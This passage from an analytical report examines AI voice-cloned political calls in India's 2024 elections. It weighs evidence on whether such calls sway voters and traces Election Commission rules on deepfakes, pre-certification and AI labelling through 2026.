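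A defender of the calls can reasonably reply that politicians already send speeches that others wrote and letters that they never signed by hand. If the candidate approved the script, the voter learns what the candidate wants to say and is wrong only about how the sound was made. That error seems minor compared with a fake of an opponent, and it should fade as people get used to cloned voices, as it did with form letters.

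This answer conflicts with the sellers' own explanation of why the calls work. Consultants told WIRED that rural voters feel important when somebody in a high position rings them. If so, the campaign is paying for voters to believe that the candidate spent half a minute on them personally. Translated messages and information about benefits would still be useful if they were labelled as AI-generated, but a labelled call might not make voters feel important. Gregory therefore has the stronger argument about unlabelled personalised calls, while Shukla and Schneier are right about much of the other authorised content.

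The two sides disagree less about labelled calls. The case for access does not depend on voters believing the voice is real. A sentence at the start of the call, in the voter's own language, saying that the voice is AI-generated would meet much of Gregory's objection, though it would not settle who may consent to the cloning of a dead person's voice.

### Whether the calls changed votes

The sellers say the calls worked. Sumit Savara told Outlook India that personalised messages from local politicians were having a huge impact. IndiaSpeaks Research Lab also reported good results, but neither he nor the lab gave figures. One provider told WIRED that people stay on the line longer for AI calls than for ordinary robocalls. That is plausible, and call logs could confirm it, but people can listen to a whole message without changing their vote.

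The visits to party offices are no better as evidence, because the visitors may already have supported the candidate. The chief minister whose voice iToConnect used had lost office by May 2024, when WIRED called him the "then" chief minister. His loss doesn't show that the calls failed, since he might have done worse without them. With no comparison group, the result is weak evidence either way.

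According to WIRED, India's National Election Study found that one in four voters decide in the last few days. Late calls could therefore affect their choice. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Pasricha that whether synthetic content changed votes was "still an unanswered question". No survey or field experiment measuring the effect of the 2024 calls has come to light since.

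The closest Indian evidence comes from experiments with ordinary recorded calls in Uttar Pradesh, reported in *Learning, Salience, and Voting* (George, Neggers and Gupta, 2026). During the 2017 state election, the researchers randomly selected 1,400 villages from a group of 3,800 with 4.2 million registered voters. Two days before voting, two telecom companies sent their subscribers in the selected villages a text message and an automated call. The messages listed any criminal charges against each major candidate, taken from the candidates' own sworn statements. The researchers then compared official polling-station results in the selected villages with those in the other villages.

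Candidates without charges won 3.4% more votes in the villages that got the messages, and candidates with charges won 2.7% fewer. These percentages are relative to each candidate's usual vote, so a candidate without charges who usually gets 10,000 votes would gain about 340. Turnout did not change. The messages persuaded an estimated 1% to 3% of recipients to vote for a candidate without charges.

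In a second experiment, in 2022, researchers chose at random which of 3,700 surveyed voters would get the messages. Those who got them were 2 percentage points more likely to report voting for a candidate without charges. They were also better informed and more likely to have candidates' criminal records in mind when they thought about the election.

These results show that an automated call, together with a text, can sway some Indian voters. If cloned-voice calls worked equally well, a campaign that reached 300,000 people would gain 3,000 to 9,000 votes, in an average seat of nearly 1.8 million voters. But there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. The messages in Uttar Pradesh gave people information that most didn't have. Before the 2022 election, only 34% could correctly say whether their own legislator faced charges. A birthday greeting contains almost no information about the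 candidate. The messages also gave facts about all the main candidates, whereas a campaign call is partisan and a rival's call may cancel it out. However, a familiar voice and the voter's own name might hold attention better than a stranger's recording, though the experiments tested neither.

Research on AI persuasion doesn't show whether the calls changed votes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) concerns written conversations, in which the system can respond to what a person says. Most of the 2024 calls were recordings that couldn't respond.

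A party could test the calls fairly cheaply with the Uttar Pradesh method, by ringing voters in randomly chosen polling areas and comparing the official results. The registry entry for those experiments, *Can we text bad politicians out of office?* (George, Ringwala and Neggers, 2026), includes an extra group of 425 villages whose messages only reminded people to get to know the candidates. A similar group could receive an ordinary recording, to separate the effect of the cloned voice from the effect of being called at all. Another could receive the cloned call with an AI label at the start. If the labelled call won as many votes as the unlabelled one, campaigns would lose their main practical reason for omitting the label.

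## What the Election Commission did and what the rules covered

The Election Commission first asked parties to label AI-generated campaign material in January 2025, more than seven months after voting ended. Its directions on AI during the 2024 election dealt with fakes on social media, which people had complained about. An older rule on bulk voice messages fitted cloned-voice calls much better, although it did not mention AI.

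By early May 2024, deepfake videos of the home minister, Amit Shah, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and two film actors had led to criminal complaints, according to Deccan Herald (2024). "Deepfake" here means an unauthorised fake, and one well-known clip from those weeks was made without AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes it as a genuine recording of a senior minister's speech, edited to reverse its meaning. A BJP delegation went to the Commission to demand urgent measures, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*.

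The group Lawyers Voice petitioned the Delhi High Court for action against deepfake videos. Its counsel proposed that officials certify political content on social media, as they already did for traditional media. The judges thought this impractical, according to Greater Kashmir's *Delhi High Court declines to interfere in deepfake video circulation case*. On 2 May they declined to make policy during an election and told the Commission to decide on the group's request by 6 May, NDTV reported. The Commission issued its directions that day, after two of the seven phases of voting.

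### The directions of 6 May, applied to a call

The Commission addressed its letter to the heads of the recognised national and state parties. According to the official summary, the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), parties must refrain from publishing and circulating deepfake audio and video. But the letter's full text, reproduced on the tax and law website TaxGuru (2024), bans such material only from parties' "social media handles", and only if it breaks existing rules.

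Parties also had to take down any such deepfake within three hours of noticing it, and to identify and warn the person responsible. They had to report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platform, and appeal to a government committee if the platform left them up. Other rules covered content that demeaned women, used children or showed cruelty to animals.

The closest duty in the letter would not cover a 30-second call in which a candidate's authorised clone greets a voter by name and asks for a vote without saying that the voice is AI, because the duty applies only to social media platforms. It forbids synthetic material that "reasonably appears to be authentic" while dishonestly or fraudulently deceiving whoever receives it. The call does appear authentic, and whether it is dishonest is arguable. The three-hour rule would not help much either, because a party cannot take back a finished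 call the way it can delete a post. Election officials in Delhi also treated the letter as a social media rule. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, lists it under social media.

Near the end of the letter, the Commission goes further and tells parties not to use, anywhere in their campaigning, AI tools that distort information or spread misinformation. This covers telephone calls. The only false information in the example is the impression that the candidate is speaking. The Commission could have called that a distortion, but it set no deadline or penalty for this instruction.

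The letter also reminded parties of existing laws, most of which apply to any medium.

| Provision cited | What it covers | The example call |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, section 66C | Fraudulent use of another person's signature, password or "unique identification feature" | A voice might count as such a feature, but the candidate agreed to its use |
| Information Technology Act, section 66D | Cheating by impersonation with a communication device or computer | A telephone counts, but a prosecutor would have to prove cheating |
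| Representation of the People Act, section 123(4); Penal Code, section 171G | False statements about a candidate, chiefly about personal character or conduct | The call makes no such statement |
| Penal Code, sections 465 and 469 | Forgery, including forgery meant to harm a reputation | Hard to apply, since the candidate approved the recording |
| Penal Code, section 505 | Statements that promote hatred between classes | Does not apply |
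| Model Code of Conduct, part I, paragraph 2 | Attacks on rivals' private lives, and unverified allegations | Does not apply |

None of these provisions requires a caller to disclose that a voice is synthetic. They would matter more if a voice were cloned without permission. If Modi had not approved the calls in his voice for a local candidate, sections 66C and 66D would both be worth testing in court.

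Critics found the directions weak even for social media. Firstpost cites an Indian Express article which objected that a warning to the person responsible was not a strong enough response and that the Commission had not mentioned WhatsApp, which had 500 million Indian users. The omission matters because Gehlot's personalised audio messages had gone out on WhatsApp.

### The older rule on bulk voice messages

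The judges had called certification impractical for social media, but the Commission had required it for bulk telephone messages since an order of 28 May 2015. The order appears in the Commission's *Compendium of Instruction on Media Related Matters* (2020). The Commission noted that parties often used recorded voice messages, and it required these to be approved under the same system as political advertisements on television. It also asked for mobile service providers to be told.

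The Election Commission of India's *Handbook on Media Matters for CEOs & DEOs* (2024), published two months before voting began, confirms that bulk voice messages need "pre-certification", or approval by an official committee before use. During the campaign in Delhi, the Election Commission of India (2024) sent a letter listing the pre-certification instructions among those officials had to follow "scrupulously".

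The rule therefore applied to the example call, whether or not the voice was synthetic. A candidate had to apply at least three days before the calls began and submit two electronic copies of the message with an attested transcript. The candidate also had to state on the application form the production cost, the languages, the number of times the advertisement would run and the price of each run. For a parliamentary candidate, a committee of the returning officer (who runs the constituency's election), an assistant and a social media expert then had two days to approve the message, order changes or refuse it.

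The committee's criteria concern content and rule out, among other things, attacks on religions, incitement to violence, obscenity and any criticism of a person by name. A friendly greeting and a request for a vote would pass easily. Neither the criteria nor the application form covers whether the voice is real. A committee could perhaps have required an AI label under its general power to refuse unfit advertisements, but only if it had noticed or been told that the voice was a clone.

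The procedure is also hard to apply to some calls. A personalised call has a separate version for each name on the list, and the handbook doesn't specify whether one transcript with a blank for the name is enough. An interactive call has no transcript until it is over, so a committee could at most approve the opening words and the instructions given to the software.

The Commission allows only parties and candidates to advertise for a party's benefit. Rathore was not a candidate when he made his calls, so the BJP would presumably have had to apply on his behalf.

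It is also unclear when the rule began to apply to the 2024 campaign. The 2015 order covers messages "during elections", and the Model Code of Conduct took effect on 16 March. The handbook describes pre-certification as a year-round duty, but does not include bulk messages in its list of media covered all year. If the rule applied only from 16 March, it did not cover the first weeks of the two months in the operator's count.

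The certification records could show whether campaigns followed the rule, and they would be a better check on the companies' claims than the parties' spending returns. Each committee must keep a register of applications, along with a transcript and an electronic copy of everything it certifies. For any cloned-voice call that went through certification, those files should contain the script, the audio, the planned number of calls and the price. They would not cover campaigns that never applied.

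Some campaigns may well not have applied for certificates. In 2007 the Commission complained that political advertisements were running on television without them, and television is much easier to monitor than private telephone calls. Officials can order a violator to stop and seize equipment, and the handbook says that ignoring the instructions amounts to contempt of court. The threat of contempt is weaker for telephone messages, because the 2004 Supreme Court order behind the system concerned television and cable, and the Commission added telephone messages itself.

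### Calling rules, personal data and the American comparison

Pre-certification gives voters no say in whether they receive a call. India's main rules on unwanted calls are the telecom regulator's Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations of 2018. They deal with commercial calls, and a request for a vote does not obviously count as one.

Data protection law offered little more. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but its rules were not issued until 2025, so its consent requirements were not yet in effect when campaigns compiled their lists of names and phone numbers. Darapaneni and colleagues also find no Indian counterpart to the European Union's limits on political targeting.

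In the United States, by contrast, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires callers to get a person's consent before ringing their mobile phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, a robocall in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in a ruling that the Act covers AI-cloned voices in robocalls, and it later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, as Darapaneni and colleagues recount.

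The ruling did not ban AI voices or require callers to disclose them. WIRED's article, which the AI Incident Database also carries, describes it as making AI voices illegal in "unsolicited calls". That is close but omits exceptions, such as a limited number of non-commercial calls to home landlines.

A campaign that made the example call to an American mobile phone would need the voter's consent, even if the candidate had approved the clone. In India, the companies treated the politician's consent as the important one. The American rule would have been a serious obstacle to the Indian business, because buying a list of numbers does not give a firm permission to call them. A label at the start of the call would not have replaced the voter's consent.

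### Labels from 2025

On 16 January 2025, before the Delhi state election, the Commission advised parties to label AI-generated or significantly altered material. Days earlier, police had registered a case against the Aam Aadmi Party over AI videos of Modi and Shah, according to Deccan Herald's Shemin Joy. The advisory covered "images, videos, audio or other materials", according to National Herald's *Transparency on AI use in poll campaigns*, and was not confined to social media. This was therefore the first request to disclose the AI voice that applied to the example call. Parties were to use a notation such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content", which would have to be spoken in a call.

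The Commission issued a further, more precise advisory in October 2025. It applied to any synthetic image, audio or video "used or disseminated for campaigning purposes" (The Morung Express, *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*). It required a label covering a tenth of the visible area or, for audio, the "initial 10% duration" (Deccan Herald). The advisory bound candidates and campaign representatives as well as parties, and the Commission issued it using its powers under Article 324 of the constitution (Business Today, 2025).

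The first tenth of a 30-second call is three seconds, which is long enough to say that the voice is AI-generated. Even people who hang up quickly would probably hear most of the label, but campaigns would have to put it where the candidate's greeting used to be. The rule is harder to apply to an interactive call because nobody knows in advance how long it will last.

The other duties suit telephone calls unevenly:

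- **Consent:** The advisory prohibits the use of a person's voice without their consent, as Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, explains. An authorised clone of a living candidate passes. A clone of Jayalalithaa could pass only if somebody else may consent for the dead.
- **Naming the creator:** Campaigns must name whoever generated the content, in its metadata or an accompanying caption. A voter listening to a call sees neither.
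- **Records:** Parties must keep records of their synthetic content for the Commission to check. This could be the most useful duty for calls, which leave no public copy.
- **Removal:** Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) describes the same three-hour limit as in 2024, again for party accounts.

In February 2026 the central government amended the Information Technology Rules, which govern companies that host or carry other people's content ("intermediaries"). Darapaneni and colleagues report that, from 20 February, intermediaries must label synthetic content prominently and embed permanent markers of its origin. Large social media companies must also ask users to declare such content when they upload it. The amendment cut the time allowed for obeying a government or court order from 36 hours to three.

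These amendments have legal force, which the Commission's 2024 directions lacked, but they seem to apply to the example call only indirectly. A campaign does not upload a telephone call to a social media site, and the person listening would not notice a marker embedded in an audio file. The amendments could most plausibly apply to the service that generates the voice, but Waghre notes that when the government proposed them in October 2025, critics questioned whether generative AI systems counted as intermediaries. A firm that runs an open-source voice model on its own computers, as some Indian makers did, might not depend on any outside service that the rules could bind.

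For the example call, then, the Commission's advisories matter more than the amended rules, and their effect depends on whether the Commission enforces them.

### Enforcement

Prateek Waghre, the former head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, argues that the Commission has not enforced its own guidance. His main example comes from the Maharashtra state election of November 2024. On the eve of polling, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked audio of people implicated in a scam, one of them from a rival party. It put up four posts within six minutes, around 11 pm. Analyses by the fact-checking organisations BOOM and Logically Facts indicated that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission had acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

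This case is hard for the Commission to explain because it involved synthetic audio on a party's official account, which the May 2024 directions covered. The fact-checkers' findings were public, and the posts stayed up for over a year, though the party might argue that nobody had formally notified it, since the Commission never defined what counted as notice. Waghre also points out that the Commission had ordered X to take down other posts in April 2024, so it was able to intervene when it chose to.

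Waghre describes a series of AI-generated posts from official BJP accounts in 2025, many of them demonising Muslims, and says that few if any followed the labelling guidance. Before the 2024 election, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media, but no party made that promise.

Waghre's evidence is about public posts, so it does not show how the Commission would treat a complaint about a call. Still, unlabelled posts on a party's account are much easier to find than unlabelled calls. If the Commission does not act on the posts, campaigns have little reason to fear a penalty for the calls.

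### Bihar in 2025 and the state elections of 2026

Campaigns made heavy use of voice clones in Bihar's state assembly election in November 2025. One campaign supplier told Rest of World that voice cloning in local dialects was "the most demanded product", according to a summary in Briefly's *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India*. Campaign teams used ElevenLabs' voice generator and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude to produce speeches in dialect for an electorate of nearly 75 million. Suppliers said they saved money by paying for AI tools instead of hiring staff. The use of dialect suggests that the language problems of 2024 had eased, though the claims again come from people selling the service.

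The summary describes distribution through social media, WhatsApp and Telegram but doesn't mention phone calls, so it doesn't establish whether the calling business of 2024 had grown. Some voters were struggling to tell what was real. NextDraft's *You’ll Come Around*, a newsletter that quotes the Rest of World report, describes videos that showed candidates campaigning in Bihar when they were not there.

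Rediff (2025) reported that for that election the Commission barred bulk voice messages in any polling area during the 48 hours before voting closed. A firm that called voters in the last two weeks, as iToConnect had done in 2023, would have had to stop two days early. This ban may matter more than a label for voters who decide last.

The Commission kept both the old pre-certification rule and the newer labelling rule for the 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. In March it again required pre-certification of political advertisements, including voice messages (News On AIR, *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media*, 2026). In April it repeated that campaigns must label AI-generated content and name its source (News On AIR, *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections*, 2026). The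 example call would by then have needed both a certificate and a spoken label. Waghre, writing before those elections, expected campaigns to keep using AI for personalised outreach.
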